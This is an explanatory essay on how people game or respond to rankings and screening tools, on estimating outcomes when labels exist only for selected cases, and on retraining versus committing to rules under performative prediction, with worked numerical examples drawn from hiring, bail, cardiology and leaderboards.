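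Applicants can improve their wording without gaming the screening process. *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers' Resumes Increases Hires* (Wiles and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly half a million people on an online job market. Those who got automated help with their writing were 8% more likely to be hired, and employers showed no sign of being less satisfied with them. The researchers argue that clear writing makes it easier for employers to see what an applicant can do.

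Sellers can game a ranking through their prices. *Ranking algorithms, learning, and pricing* (Bar-Isaac and Shelegia, 2025) models a seller that sells through a platform, which takes a fee, and at no cost through its own website. The platform sees only the sales on its own site. If these are high, it concludes that the product is appealing and promotes the seller again. The seller can raise its platform sales by charging more on its own website, so that more customers buy through the platform.

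Suppose the product is worth $100 to everyone who likes it, and the platform's fee is $40. The seller charges $100 on the platform and offers a discount of *d* dollars on its own website. Customers differ in the discount they need before they will buy direct. The amounts are spread evenly from −$20 (they would pay $20 extra to avoid the platform) to $100. A share (*d* + 20)/120 of interested customers therefore buys direct, and each of them earns the seller 40 − *d* dollars more than a sale on the platform. The extra profit per interested customer is:

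(40 − *d*) × (*d* + 20)/120

This is largest when *d* is $10, and a quarter of interested customers then buy direct. If the seller drops the discount, only a sixth do. Sales on the platform rise by 11%, as they would if 11% more people liked the product. Dropping the discount costs the seller about 83 cents per interested customer, which is worth paying if promotion brings in enough new business.

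In the model, the platform expects sellers to raise their direct prices, so it can still work out how appealing a product is. Sellers have to raise them anyway, because a seller who kept the full discount would look less appealing than it really was. The platform may even demand higher sales than it needs to strengthen this pressure. Bar-Isaac and Shelegia do not test this theoretical prediction on data from real sellers.

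The website Chatbot Arena ranks AI models. Visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the site turns the votes into scores. Singh, Nan, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a few developers had privately tested many unreleased versions of their models there and could then publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4 in April 2025.

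Picking the highest of many scores exaggerates quality even if all the versions are equally good. If chance typically moves each score by 10 points in either direction, the highest of 27 will be about 20 points too high on average. New votes after the release gradually correct this error, but they can't correct for a developer that enters one model and releases another. Meta entered a version tuned for conversation, which reached second place in April 2025, while the version it had released to the public came 32nd.

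Developers can also train their models on questions from Arena. When Singh and colleagues did this, a model's win rate on a test with similar questions more than doubled. Whether that counts as gaming or improvement depends on what people take the score to mean. The model has become better at the kind of question Arena visitors ask, but the ranking could mislead a company that uses it as a guide to legal or medical work.

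### Improvement

A ranking can make people work harder if they have a realistic chance of moving up. In *How the Design of Ranking Systems and Ability Affect Physician Effort* (Huesmann, Ndiaye and colleagues, 2024), 112 hospital physicians and 240 medical students made a series of abstract treatment decisions. More effort was costly to the participant but made a good outcome for the patient more likely. The researchers used a test to divide participants into high- and low-ability groups. Only the high-ability group could reach the best of the four possible outcomes, and only the low-ability group could end up with the worst.

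Participants made these decisions under five ranking systems, knowing that their group would see the results of one of them at the end. The most detailed system, which gave each of the four outcomes its own rank, raised average effort by about 5% compared with no ranking. A system that only separated the best outcome from the rest lowered effort by about 13%. High-ability participants worked harder when there was a top rank to win. Low-ability participants never worked harder than they did without a ranking, and they reduced their effort sharply unless the system included both thresholds that mattered for them.

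The comparisons between ranking systems are more reliable than the comparisons with no ranking, because everyone made their unranked decisions first and may have changed their approach as the session went on. Participants also couldn't game the rankings by choosing their patients or misreporting outcomes, so they could improve their rank only through effort.

In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing report cards with death rates for heart bypass surgery. The states adjusted the rates for how ill the patients were, but no adjustment accounts for everything a surgeon can see. Surgeons could therefore improve their published rate by avoiding patients who were sicker than their records suggested.

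Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, compared elderly heart patients in these two states with similar patients elsewhere, before and after the report cards appeared. Operations shifted towards healthier patients. Patients were also better matched to hospitals, but overall, spending rose and patients' health got worse, especially among the sickest. The researchers could see this harm because they followed people who might have needed surgery, including those whom surgeons turned away, who would be missing from death rates among surgical patients. The study covers only the first few years, so surgeons and patients may have adapted better later.

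Some surgeons also improved. Kolstad (2013), in *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic*, used the Pennsylvania report cards to separate two motives a poor rating might give a surgeon to improve, the fear of losing patients and unhappiness that colleagues were doing better. Surgeons responded about four times as strongly to news about their own performance as to the financial incentive. Both studies can be right, because surgeons may have taken more care with the patients they accepted while becoming more reluctant to accept the riskiest ones.

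### Entry and exit

Applicants can also respond to a screening method by dropping out. For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?*, Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci (2024) advertised a real web developer job in the United States. They invited all 726 applicants, about three-quarters of them men, to answer five written interview questions. In the invitation, they told a randomly chosen group that AI would evaluate the answers and told the rest that a hiring team would.

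| | Human evaluation | AI evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Women who completed the interview | 52% | 69% |
| Men who completed the interview | 60% | 48% |

The qualifications of the people who finished did not measurably change. In a separate survey of 129 people in the tech workforce, women expected more bias against them from human evaluators than from AI, while men expected no difference. This fits the results, but the survey asked different people about a hypothetical application, so it can't show why the real applicants stayed or left. The experiment was also small, with only about 55 women in the AI group, judging by the published completion rates. Women made up 29% of those who finished under AI evaluation and 22% under human evaluation, but the difference is not statistically significant.

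This pattern did not appear in a larger experiment by the same three researchers and Edwin Ip, reported in *A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026). They advertised three tech jobs in 2024 and received 3,296 applications. They asked 2,535 of the applicants to record answers to interview questions, with no interviewer present, and told about half of them that AI would evaluate the recordings. Completion was 3 percentage points lower in the group told about AI, a difference that could be due to chance, and the AI label did not affect men and women differently. The two experiments used different interview formats and took place more than two years apart, so the label may have mattered in only one of them. Still, the later result makes it risky to assume that announcing AI evaluation will bring in more women.

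The recording itself made a much bigger difference. Only 40% of the applicants completed a recorded interview, whereas 68% of the 94 people invited to a live video call took part. A control group only had to click a link to say they were still interested, and 85% did, so a comparison with them exaggerates the effect of the format. Women were as likely as men to click the link but 5 percentage points less likely to complete a recorded interview.

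The recorded interview cut the number of applicants without raising their quality, as measured by résumé scores. Among the quarter of applicants with the best scores, 40% completed it, the same as in the whole group. In a follow-up survey of 606 people with suitable skills, those who imagined being invited to a recorded interview thought that 35% of applicants had been invited, while those who imagined a live interview thought that 21% had. They also considered the recorded version less fair. A recorded interview costs an employer little, so people may reasonably take the invitation as a weaker sign of interest.

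On a sales platform, products can also enter and exit. Zhang, Tong, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *AI orchestrator*, used 1.7 million observations from a food-sharing platform that switched from recommending products by location to recommending them by popularity, and later by each user's tastes. After the switch to popularity, sellers concentrated on a few products. After the switch to personal tastes, they introduced more new ones. According to *The Algorithm Doesn’t Recommend — It Orchestrates Strategy*, a newsletter article about the study, this is because a new product has no ratings and so gets little exposure in a ranking based on ratings.

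The switch to popularity raised the revenue of small sellers and reduced that of the biggest, while personalisation mostly helped the biggest. The food platform had previously recommended whatever was nearby, so well-rated small sellers may have had more to gain. This may explain why the result differs from that of the simulated social network, in which a popularity ranking hid almost every post.

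Sellers can earn more simply by getting more exposure, so the revenue figures don't measure their response alone. Personalisation also came after the popularity ranking, so its effect may depend on how sellers had already adapted to that ranking.

### Which responses make a measure less informative?

Gaming does the most damage when some people do more of it than others. If every applicant exaggerated by the same amount, their order would stay the same and the employer would only have to raise the cut-off. But Goergen and colleagues found a larger shift among younger people, so a score for analytical thinking would partly measure age. Likewise, a screening model that favours its own writing partly measures who used a language model, and a leaderboard partly measures who could test the most versions. In the pricing model, the platform learns as much as before, and the harm is instead that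 customers pay higher prices on the seller's website.

The best evidence that quality improved comes from Kolstad's study of surgeons. The extra effort in the physician experiment was only a choice in an abstract task, and nobody measured whether the food on the food platform got better. But the same report cards also encouraged surgeons to avoid risky patients, which made the published death rates a worse guide to skill. An official looking only at falling death rates could not have told how much of the fall came from better surgery.

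A score's accuracy for people who stay in a selection process doesn't show how accurate it would be for those who leave. Avery and colleagues checked applicants' careers a year after they applied. The AI's interview scores predicted outcomes such as finding a new job or holding a senior position at least twice as well as human recruiters' scores, even though many applicants knew that AI would evaluate them. But only the 40% who completed a recorded interview had a score to check, so the result doesn't show how well the AI would have judged the other 60%.

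## What can be learned when outcomes are seen only for those selected?

Some outcomes are missing because applicants drop out of an interview, but many more are missing because a decision-maker said no. A judge who jails a defendant until trial never learns whether that person would have come back to court, and a bank or an employer never learns how the people it turned down would have done. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) uses bail to illustrate this problem of selective labels, where a label is the outcome a model learns to predict. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) lists other settings where it occurs, including insurance, tax audits, government inspections and recommender systems.

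Click logs also have selective labels, since nobody can click an item that the site never shows. They are harder to interpret than court records, where a jailed defendant's outcome is left blank and an analyst can count the missing outcomes. A click log records "no click" whether a visitor saw the item and passed it over or never scrolled down to it.

The simplest approach is to learn from the accepted cases alone. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example of how this can fail. Every rule in a certain range accepts only people with one feature, all of whom turn out well. The decision-maker therefore sees only successes, and retraining on them provides no information about people without the feature.

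### When the records explain who was selected

If a decision-maker selected people only on recorded features, accepted and rejected people with the same record differ only by chance, so the outcomes of the accepted can be used to estimate those of the rejected. Statisticians call the unseen outcomes *missing at random* in this case. The estimates are poor if the decision-maker also used something the records omit, such as how ill a patient looked or what a defendant's lawyer argued.

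Medical researchers have long known this problem as *verification bias*. It distorts the measured accuracy of a test when only some patients have their diagnosis checked. Suppose 100 people have a disease and a quick test flags 60 of them. Doctors order a biopsy for everyone the test flags, but for only one in ten of the people it clears. The biopsies confirm the 60 cases the test caught and about four of the 40 it missed. The test then appears to catch 60 of 64 cases, or 94%, when it really catches 60%.

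Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983. In the example, doctors biopsied one in ten of the people the test cleared, so each missed case they found stands for ten. Four missed cases become 40, and the estimate returns to 60%. This is a form of *inverse propensity weighting*, which corrects for uneven observation by weighting each observed case by one over its chance of being observed. For N cases in total, the estimated average outcome is:

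(1/N) × Σ *y*ᵢ / *e*ᵢ

The sum runs over the observed cases. For each one, *y*ᵢ is the outcome and *e*ᵢ is the chance of observing a case with that record.

A website can correct its clicks for position in the same way. Suppose that all of its 1,000 visitors look at the top result and 200 click it, while only a quarter look at the fourth result and 80 click it. Dividing clicks by the share of visitors who looked gives 200 for the top result and 80/0.25 = 320 for the fourth. The fourth result is more appealing, because 32% of the people who saw it clicked it, compared with 20% for the top result, but a site that ranked by raw clicks would still rank it below the top result.

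The site can estimate the share who look by moving items between places at random, as the Powermeter extension did. If the same items get a quarter as many clicks in fourth place as at the top, the share for fourth place is a quarter. This assumes position affects only whether people look. But people may also click Google's first result because they trust Google to put the best one there, and that trust may help a weak result more than a strong one. In that case, no single ratio can correct the clicks for every item.

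Weighting also becomes unreliable when the chance of observation is small. If only 1% of visitors look at an item, each click counts as 100, and one accidental click can move the item up the ranking. If the chance is zero, weighting can't help because there are no observations to weight. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that this is common with selective labels, because the cases that people find easiest to reject never enter the data. If every judge would jail a certain kind of defendant, the data can't show how such defendants behave when released.

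### A strict reviewer and a lenient one

Suppose a firm randomly divides 200 applicants between two reviewers. The applicants' résumés are so similar that a model given only the résumés could not tell them apart. But the reviewers also read cover letters, which the firm does not keep.

| | Strict reviewer | Lenient reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Interviewed | 50 | 80 |
| Succeeded in the interview | 20 (40%) | 28 (35%) |
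| Rejected, so outcome unknown | 50 | 20 |

If the firm employed only the strict reviewer, it might conclude that 40% of such applicants would succeed. Weighting by the résumé would give the same estimate. Based on the résumé alone, each applicant had a 50% chance of an interview, so each of the 20 successes counts twice, which makes 40 out of 100.

The lenient reviewer's results can be used to estimate the success rate of applicants whom the strict reviewer would narrowly reject. This assumes that the lenient reviewer would interview everyone the strict reviewer would, plus 30 more. The firm assigned applicants at random, so the two groups should be alike, and the 50 applicants in the lenient reviewer's group whom both reviewers would interview should also produce 20 successes. The lenient reviewer's other eight successes must then come from the 30 marginal applicants, a success rate of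 8/30 = 26.7%.

This figure matters if the firm is deciding how many people to interview. Suppose an interview is worthwhile when the applicant has at least a 30% chance of success. The 30 applicants whom the firm would add by being more lenient are then, on average, not worth interviewing. The reviewers' overall success rates are misleading here because they are averages that include the strongest applicants. Going by the strict reviewer's 40%, the firm would interview more people, and going by the lenient reviewer's 35%, it would conclude that 80 is not too many.

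The success rate of all 100 applicants also depends on the 20 whom even the lenient reviewer rejects. The rate is 28% if none of them would succeed and 48% if all of them would. Such limits, which hold whatever the missing outcomes are, are called *bounds*. The strict reviewer's results alone give bounds of 20% and 70%, so the lenient reviewer's 30 extra interviews narrow the range from 50 percentage points to 20.

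The firm can narrow the range further by assuming that the success rate of each added group keeps falling as reviewers become more lenient. The rate was 40% for the first 50 applicants and 26.7% for the next 30, so it would be at most 26.7% for the last 20. That adds at most 5.3 successes, which narrows the range to between 28% and 33.3%. Under this assumption, the strict reviewer's 40% overstates the success rate for all 100 applicants by at least 6.7 points.

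Each step needs a stronger assumption than the one before. The range of 28% to 48% assumes only that the lenient reviewer's applicants are typical. The 26.7% also assumes that the strict reviewer's picks are a subset of the lenient reviewer's. If one reviewer favours good grades and the other favours unusual careers, the eight extra successes are a net difference between two overlapping groups, and 26.7% is not the success rate of any group. The upper limit of 33.3% depends on an assumption about people nobody interviewed. Both reviewers might be rejecting career changers who would do very well, and the firm's data could not show it.

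Economists call these comparisons leniency designs. They also use them to measure how a decision affects people or firms, such as how much a patent helps a startup. *Leniency Designs* (2025), a practical manual, states two conditions: cases must reach decision-makers at random, or nearly so, and the decision-maker must affect outcomes only through the decision. A reviewer who also gave applicants interview tips would violate the second condition.

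The 26.7% figure is also subject to chance. Its standard error is about 20 percentage points with 100 applicants per reviewer, which would make it almost useless, and about two points with 10,000 each. Chance can also bias the result when many reviewers handle few cases each, because the same cases determine both how lenient a reviewer seems and how well that reviewer's applicants do. One solution is to leave each case out when calculating the leniency of the reviewer who handled it.

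### Could an algorithm choose better than judges?

*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used differences between judges to study bail in New York City. The data covered 554,689 defendants arrested between 2008 and 2013. Judges released about 74% of them to await trial, and about 15% of those released missed a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm to predict who would miss a court date, based on age, current charge and criminal history.

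Some of the judges' mistakes were directly visible. Judges released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. In a simulation where the algorithm made every decision, it could cut failures to appear, which the paper counts as crime, by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people. Or it could cut jailing by up to 41.9% with no increase in failures to appear.

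Both figures depend on missing outcomes, because the algorithm would release some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers estimated these outcomes from those of released defendants with similar records. If judges had jailed people for good reasons that the records omit, the estimates would make those people look safer than they were. The researchers repeated the calculation assuming that jailed defendants were riskier than released ones with the same record, and the algorithm still did better than the judges.

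Comparing strict and lenient reviewers avoids the need to guess how rejected applicants would have done. Suppose an algorithm chooses 50 applicants from the 80 whom the lenient reviewer interviewed. The firm knows how all 80 did, so it can count the successes among the algorithm's 50. If there are more than 20, the algorithm has done better than the strict reviewer, who also chose 50 applicants and had 20 successes.

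In New York, work schedules largely determined which judge heard a case, so assignment was close to random. Kleinberg and colleagues started with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released and simulated jailing more of them, beginning with those the algorithm rated as highest risk. This approach could match the strictest judges' reduction in failures to appear by jailing only about half as many extra people as those judges did.

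This comparison gives stronger evidence than the simulation, but for a narrower claim. The lenient judges had already jailed some defendants, partly because of what they saw in court. The comparison therefore shows that an algorithm can improve on a judge's initial selection, but not that it could replace the judge. It also can't test the release of anyone whom lenient judges jail, so the 41.9% still depends on filled-in outcomes.

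Another objection is that judges may care about more than whether defendants miss court. They may jail a low-risk defendant because they are worried about violence, or release a high-risk one because they are thinking of the defendant's children. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the algorithm could also reduce violent crime and racial disparities in jailing, which answers part of the objection. But the data do not measure every harm that jail does to a family.

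A simulation also does not show what happens when real judges receive the predictions. Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, point out that officials who disagree with a tool's goals may ignore it. They also note that places that jailed fewer people after adopting risk scores were often reforming prosecution at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much the scores contributed.

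### When the ranking turns upside down

The strict reviewer's data gave a success rate that was too high, but selective labels can also make a model rank people in the wrong order. Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found this in models that predict heart disease from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Some forms of the disease show up clearly on an ECG and others may not. Doctors confirm the diagnosis by *catheterisation*, passing a thin tube into the heart's arteries, and do so only for patients they already suspect have the disease.

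A made-up example shows how the order can reverse. It has 1,000 patients with a normal ECG and 1,000 with an abnormal one. In each group, 100 have a form of the disease that an ECG can't detect. Another 300 in the abnormal group have a form that it can. Doctors test 90% of patients with an abnormal ECG, whatever else they observe. In the normal group, only the 100 people with the disease have chest pain. Doctors test 90% of them and 10% of the others.

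| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| Ill, among all patients | 10% | 40% |
| Ill, among tested patients | 50% (90 of 180) | 40% (360 of 900) |
| Ill, among untested patients | 1.2% (10 of 820) | 40% (40 of 100) |

A model trained on the tested patients would correctly learn that those with a normal ECG were more often ill. If a hospital then used the model to decide which untested patients needed a closer look, it would put the people with the lowest risk first.

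Weighting by the ECG doesn't help, because all tested patients with a normal ECG get the same weight, so the share who are ill stays at half. But if the hospital had recorded chest pain, the analyst could weight each patient by 1 divided by their true chance of being tested. The 90 ill patients would then count as 100 and the 90 healthy ones as 900, which gives the correct 10%. Schubert and colleagues found the same pattern in a more detailed simulation. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a random patient who has the outcome higher than one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. Among untested patients, accuracy was 0.38 both without weights and with weights based on the model's own inputs, but 0.64 with weights based on the true chances of testing.

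The researchers trained three models on real emergency visits to a US hospital that led to catheterisation. The models predicted who would receive a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, and scored 0.74 to 0.77 among catheterised patients. The researchers then applied the models to 65,854 visits after which doctors ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress test. These patients had no confirmed diagnosis, so they checked the predictions against major heart problems and deaths over the next 30 days. The scores fell to between 0.38 and 0.48, which means patients the models rated as riskier tended to do better.

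Results from models trained on a Chongqing hospital's records to detect specific forms of the disease suggest the cause. The models for three types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71 among the untested American patients. The model for unstable angina, which can leave the ECG normal, scored 0.31. Of the tenth of patients it rated lowest-risk, 34.3% had a major heart problem or died within 30 days, compared with 5.7% of the tenth it rated highest-risk.

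This closely matches the theory, but the outcome for untested patients is only a proxy for undiagnosed disease, as the researchers acknowledge. Doctors may also avoid catheterising frail patients, who are more likely to die of other causes, and that could explain part of the reversal. Either way, a good score among tested patients is weak evidence about untested ones, and a narrower diagnosis that the ECG can detect may be a better target than a broad one.

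### How wrong could the answer be?

An analyst who doesn't know what drove selection can try to limit the possible error. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes that many earlier methods assumed that selection depended only on recorded features. A weaker assumption is that selected and unselected people with the same record differ by no more than a stated amount. For example, the firm might assume that applicants whom the strict reviewer rejects would succeed at least half as often as those who got an interview, but no more often than them. Their success rate would then be between 20% and 40%, and the rate for all 100 applicants would be between 30% and 40%. The choice of half is a judgement, but anyone who disagrees can substitute another figure and see how the answer changes.

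Bounds can sometimes settle a practical question even if they leave the success rate uncertain. US employment law can forbid a selection method that disadvantages a protected group if a less discriminatory one would serve the employer as well. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, ask when selective labels can show that such an alternative exists. They study the *fairness-accuracy frontier*, the set of best available trade-offs. An algorithm is on the frontier if no other is at least as good on fairness and on accuracy for each of two groups, and better on at least one of these three measures.

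They measure accuracy by the share of wrong decisions and fairness by how close the two groups' acceptance rates are. Acceptance rates don't depend on outcomes, so only the accuracy is uncertain. For some decisions, even this uncertainty may not matter. If 90 of 100 similar applicants got a loan and 80 of them repaid, at least 80 of the 100 would repay, whatever the other ten would have done, so accepting such people is more accurate than rejecting them.

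Liu, Molinari and Velez give a test for whether an existing algorithm could be on the frontier under at least one possible set of missing outcomes. If it could not, they construct a single replacement that is more accurate for both groups and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. If the outcomes are missing at random and every kind of person has some chance of selection, they can estimate the frontier itself, with a margin of error, by inverse propensity weighting. The October 2026 draft does not yet apply these methods to real data, so it is unclear how often missing outcomes will make it impossible to tell whether an algorithm in use is on the frontier.

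A hospital with a model trained on its own patients may want to know how badly the model could do elsewhere. Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), in *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, derived a limit for this:

average error in the population ≤ average over selected patients of (*w* × *φ* × error)

The weight *w* corrects for known causes of selection, such as income, by giving more influence to kinds of patients who are rarer in the hospital than in the population. The factor *φ* (phi) covers causes of selection, such as disability, that the hospital has recorded but whose full distribution in the population is unknown. For each patient, *φ* uses the value of those causes that would make similar patients most common.

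The researchers tested their method on health data from 255,612 Americans, simulating the selection so that they could compare their upper limit with the true error. The limit was at or above the true error, within a small tolerance, in 97% of cases, compared with 82% for the next best method. This comparison favours their method, because the others try to estimate the error rather than exceed it. The limit was only moderately above the true error on average, so it did not succeed just by being uselessly high.

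They also tested the method on real selection, using a model trained at one Boston hospital and a national dataset to represent the population. For high blood pressure and diabetes, where they could check the result, the limit was close to the true loss of accuracy. The method assumes that the hospital's records include every cause of selection and that every kind of patient had some chance of being in them. It would offer no protection if doctors chose patients because of unrecorded pain, as in the ECG example.

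### What no method recovers without new information

Two different populations can produce the same selected data. In the example of the two reviewers, the firm's records would be identical whether all 20 of the remaining applicants would have failed or all would have succeeded. *Towards a Holistic Understanding of Selection Bias for Causal Effect Identification* (Qiu, Kovačević and colleagues, 2026) identifies which assumptions rule out such ambiguity when researchers estimate the average effect of a treatment. One is that outcomes follow a smooth mathematical curve from a known family. If ability followed a bell curve, for instance, the firm could work out the lower half from the upper half it sees. But it could not check that the lower half had this shape without data from it.

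Outside information can replace some of the missing outcomes. Balachandar and colleagues used the known frequency of breast cancer to study 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram over ten years, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those. On these figures alone, the share of all the women with cancer could be anywhere from 1.5% to 50.5%. National statistics suggested about 2%, which implies a rate of about 1% among the women without a mammogram:

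(0.02 − 0.51 × 0.03) / 0.49 ≈ 0.01

This figure doesn't show which of those women have cancer, so the researchers needed further assumptions to estimate individual risks. One was that some features, such as height, affect a woman's chance of being tested only through her risk of the disease. The national figure may also be too high for these women, because they volunteered for a medical database and such volunteers tend to be healthier than average. Employers rarely have a comparable figure, because nobody publishes the share of rejected applicants who would have done well.

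Experts can also estimate outcomes that no one will ever observe. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for neurological patients, whose treatment determines whether anyone can learn if they would have recovered. It evaluates models separately on patients whose outcome is certain and on those with only an expert's estimate. The separate results show how a model does on the uncertain cases. But if the experts share the beliefs that guided the original treatment, a model could agree with them and repeat their mistakes.

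Weighting, comparisons of reviewers and bounds also address only the problem of unseen outcomes. Even a complete set of outcomes would describe how people behaved under the old rule, and they may behave differently under a new one.

The hiring study by Li, Raymond and Bergman used three methods of this kind to judge applicants whom the firm had not interviewed, but a firm can also deliberately collect some of the missing outcomes. *Hidden Tails* (2026) addresses which ones to collect when the main concern is the average loss among the worst outcomes. It ranks each kind of new observation by how much it would narrow the bounds on that loss per unit of cost. For the firm with two reviewers, all the remaining uncertainty about the overall success rate comes from the 20 applicants whom both would reject, so an extra interview is informative only if it goes to one of them.

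## Should a designer retrain until the rule settles, or commit to a different rule?

When people respond to a rule, its designer can keep retraining it until retraining no longer changes it, or commit to the rule that will do best once people have responded.

To compare the two approaches, let Risk(θ, D) be the average error of rule θ on data D. As before, D(θ) is the data that people produce when rule θ is in use. A rule θₛ is *performatively stable* if, for every other rule θ:

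Risk(θₛ, D(θₛ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θₛ))

A rule θₒ is *performatively optimal* if, for every other rule θ:

Risk(θₒ, D(θₒ)) ≤ Risk(θ, D(θ))

A stable rule performs better than the alternatives on the data it produces, but an alternative could still do better if it were used and produced its own data. An optimal rule is one for which no such alternative exists.

A designer can check whether a rule is stable by refitting it to the data collected under it and seeing whether it changes. Optimality is much harder to check, because the existing data don't show how people would respond to a rule nobody has used. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable rule to an echo chamber, where the designer hears nothing that challenges the rule even if a better one exists.

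A stable rule can even be the worst one available. In the earlier example of an event that happens with exactly the announced probability, every forecast is stable. But announcing 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25, the largest possible, while announcing 0% or 100% gives no error. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, note that earlier researchers found other extreme cases in which a stable rule has the largest error of any rule.

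### When does retraining settle?

In the earlier traffic example, the share of drivers who take the bridge is 0.8 − 0.5*ŷ*, where *ŷ* is the forecast. Suppose the service starts with a forecast of 80% and then each day publishes the share recorded the day before. Its forecasts will be 80%, 40%, 60%, 50%, 55% and so on, approaching 53.3% and halving the distance to it each time. If drivers responded twice as strongly, so that the share was 1 − *ŷ*, the forecasts would alternate between 80% and 20% forever.

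Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result, which depends on three quantities. The first is *sensitivity*, ε (epsilon), which limits how strongly the data respond to the rule. If two rules differ by *d*, the data they produce differ by at most ε × *d*. The difference between two sets of data is the smallest average distance the points in one must move to match the other.

The other two quantities describe how the error varies with the rule. *Strong convexity*, γ (gamma), is the least curvature the error can have. A graph of error against the rule is then a bowl with a clear lowest point, rather than a flat valley where many rules do equally well. *Smoothness*, β (beta), limits how much the slope of this graph changes when a data point moves. Retraining converges to a single stable rule, wherever it starts, if:

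ε < γ/β

The proof compares two rules a distance *d* apart and refits each to the data it produces. The two sets of data differ by at most ε*d*, so the slopes of the two error curves differ by at most βε*d* at any point. The first curve's slope is zero at its lowest point, so the second curve's slope there is at most βε*d*. Since the second curve's slope changes at a rate of at least γ, its lowest point can't be more than βε*d*/γ away. The refitted rules are therefore at most εβ/γ times as far apart as the original ones.

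If this factor is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two rules closer together, so retraining settles on the same rule from every starting point. In the first traffic example, with squared error, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.5, so the factor is 0.5, which matches the shrinking gaps in the forecasts.

Perdomo and colleagues also showed that retraining can fail if any one of the assumptions is violated. If the error follows a straight line instead of a bowl-shaped curve, the best fit is always at one end of the permitted range, and a tiny change in the data can move it to the other end. In their example, retraining alternates between −1 and 1 however weakly people respond.

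Sensitivity can be a problem when decisions depend on a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo give the example of schools that offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below some level. A tiny change in the prediction can decide whether a student gets help, and perhaps whether the student graduates.

The choice between retraining and commitment matters less when people respond only weakly (ε is small), because retraining then ends close to the best rule. Perdomo and colleagues proved that a stable rule and an optimal rule are at most 2*L*ε/γ apart, where *L* limits how much the error on one case changes when its data move by one unit.

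Retraining also settles more easily if some of the data don't respond to the rule. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, found that if a share α (alpha) of the data is unaffected, the factor falls to (1 − α)εβ/γ. When half the data are unaffected, retraining can settle at twice the sensitivity. But if those data change for outside reasons, such as a recession, the stable rule moves and retraining has to keep adjusting to it.

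### A score that people can game

*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) compares retraining with commitment for scores that people can game. One of its examples is a search engine that judges websites by their text. If nobody gamed the engine, the feature it measures would equal a site's quality, *q*. But owners can improve their ranking by adding the right phrases, and they differ in this gaming ability, *g*.

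The engine scores each site by multiplying its feature by a weight *b*. The more the feature counts, the more owners work on it, so each of them adds *b* × *g*. The engine sees *q* + *bg* and gives a score of *b*(*q* + *bg*). To keep the algebra short, measure *q* and *g* from their averages, and assume that they are independent and that *q* has a variance of 1. If *g* has a variance of *k*, the average squared difference between score and quality is:

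error = (1 − *b*)² + *kb*⁴

The first term is large when the engine gives too little weight to real differences in quality, and the second is large when it rewards gaming. (Frankel and Kartik use other letters, and their *k* is the square root of this one.)

An engine that retrains will run a regression of quality on the feature, using data from sites that responded to the old weight. The regression gives:

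new *b* = 1/(1 + *kb*²)

Let *k* be 1, so that sites differ as much in gaming ability as in quality. The engine fits its first rule to data from before anyone gamed the feature, and correctly finds a weight of 1. Owners respond by gaming the feature, which makes it much less reliable, so the next regression gives a weight of 0.5. Owners then game less, the feature becomes more reliable, and the weight rises to 0.8. Further retraining gives 0.61, 0.73 and 0.65, and the weight eventually settles near 0.68.

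| Policy (*k* = 1) | Weight used | Weight that best fits the resulting data | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the feature | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Keep the first weight | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Retrain until it settles | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.318 |
| Commit to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.289 |

Retraining removes most of the error. An engine that never updated its first rule would do no better than one that gave every site the same score. But a fixed weight of 0.59 has an error 9% below that of the stable weight.

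### Why the best weight doesn't fit its own data

Gaming causes error by hiding part of the information about quality, and the engine may add to that error by making poor use of the information that remains. At the stable weight of 0.68, the regression makes the best use of the data, so all of the error comes from gaming.

If the engine lowers the weight by 0.01, owners game a little less, which reduces the error by about 0.006. The engine also makes slightly worse use of the data, but small departures from the best fit add little error, here about 0.0004, so the total error falls. With each further reduction in the weight, the first effect shrinks and the second grows, until they balance at 0.59.

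Statisticians often shrink a rule's weights to stop it from fitting noise in a small sample. Frankel and Kartik give a different reason for shrinking them, which would apply even to an engine with unlimited data.

After the engine adopts the weight of 0.59, an analyst who studies the new data will find that 0.74 fits them better. On those data, the change would cut the error from 0.289 to 0.258, and a test on a separate sample of the same sites would confirm the improvement. But once the engine switches to 0.74, site owners game the ranking more and the error rises to 0.370. If the engine keeps retraining, it ends up back at 0.68.

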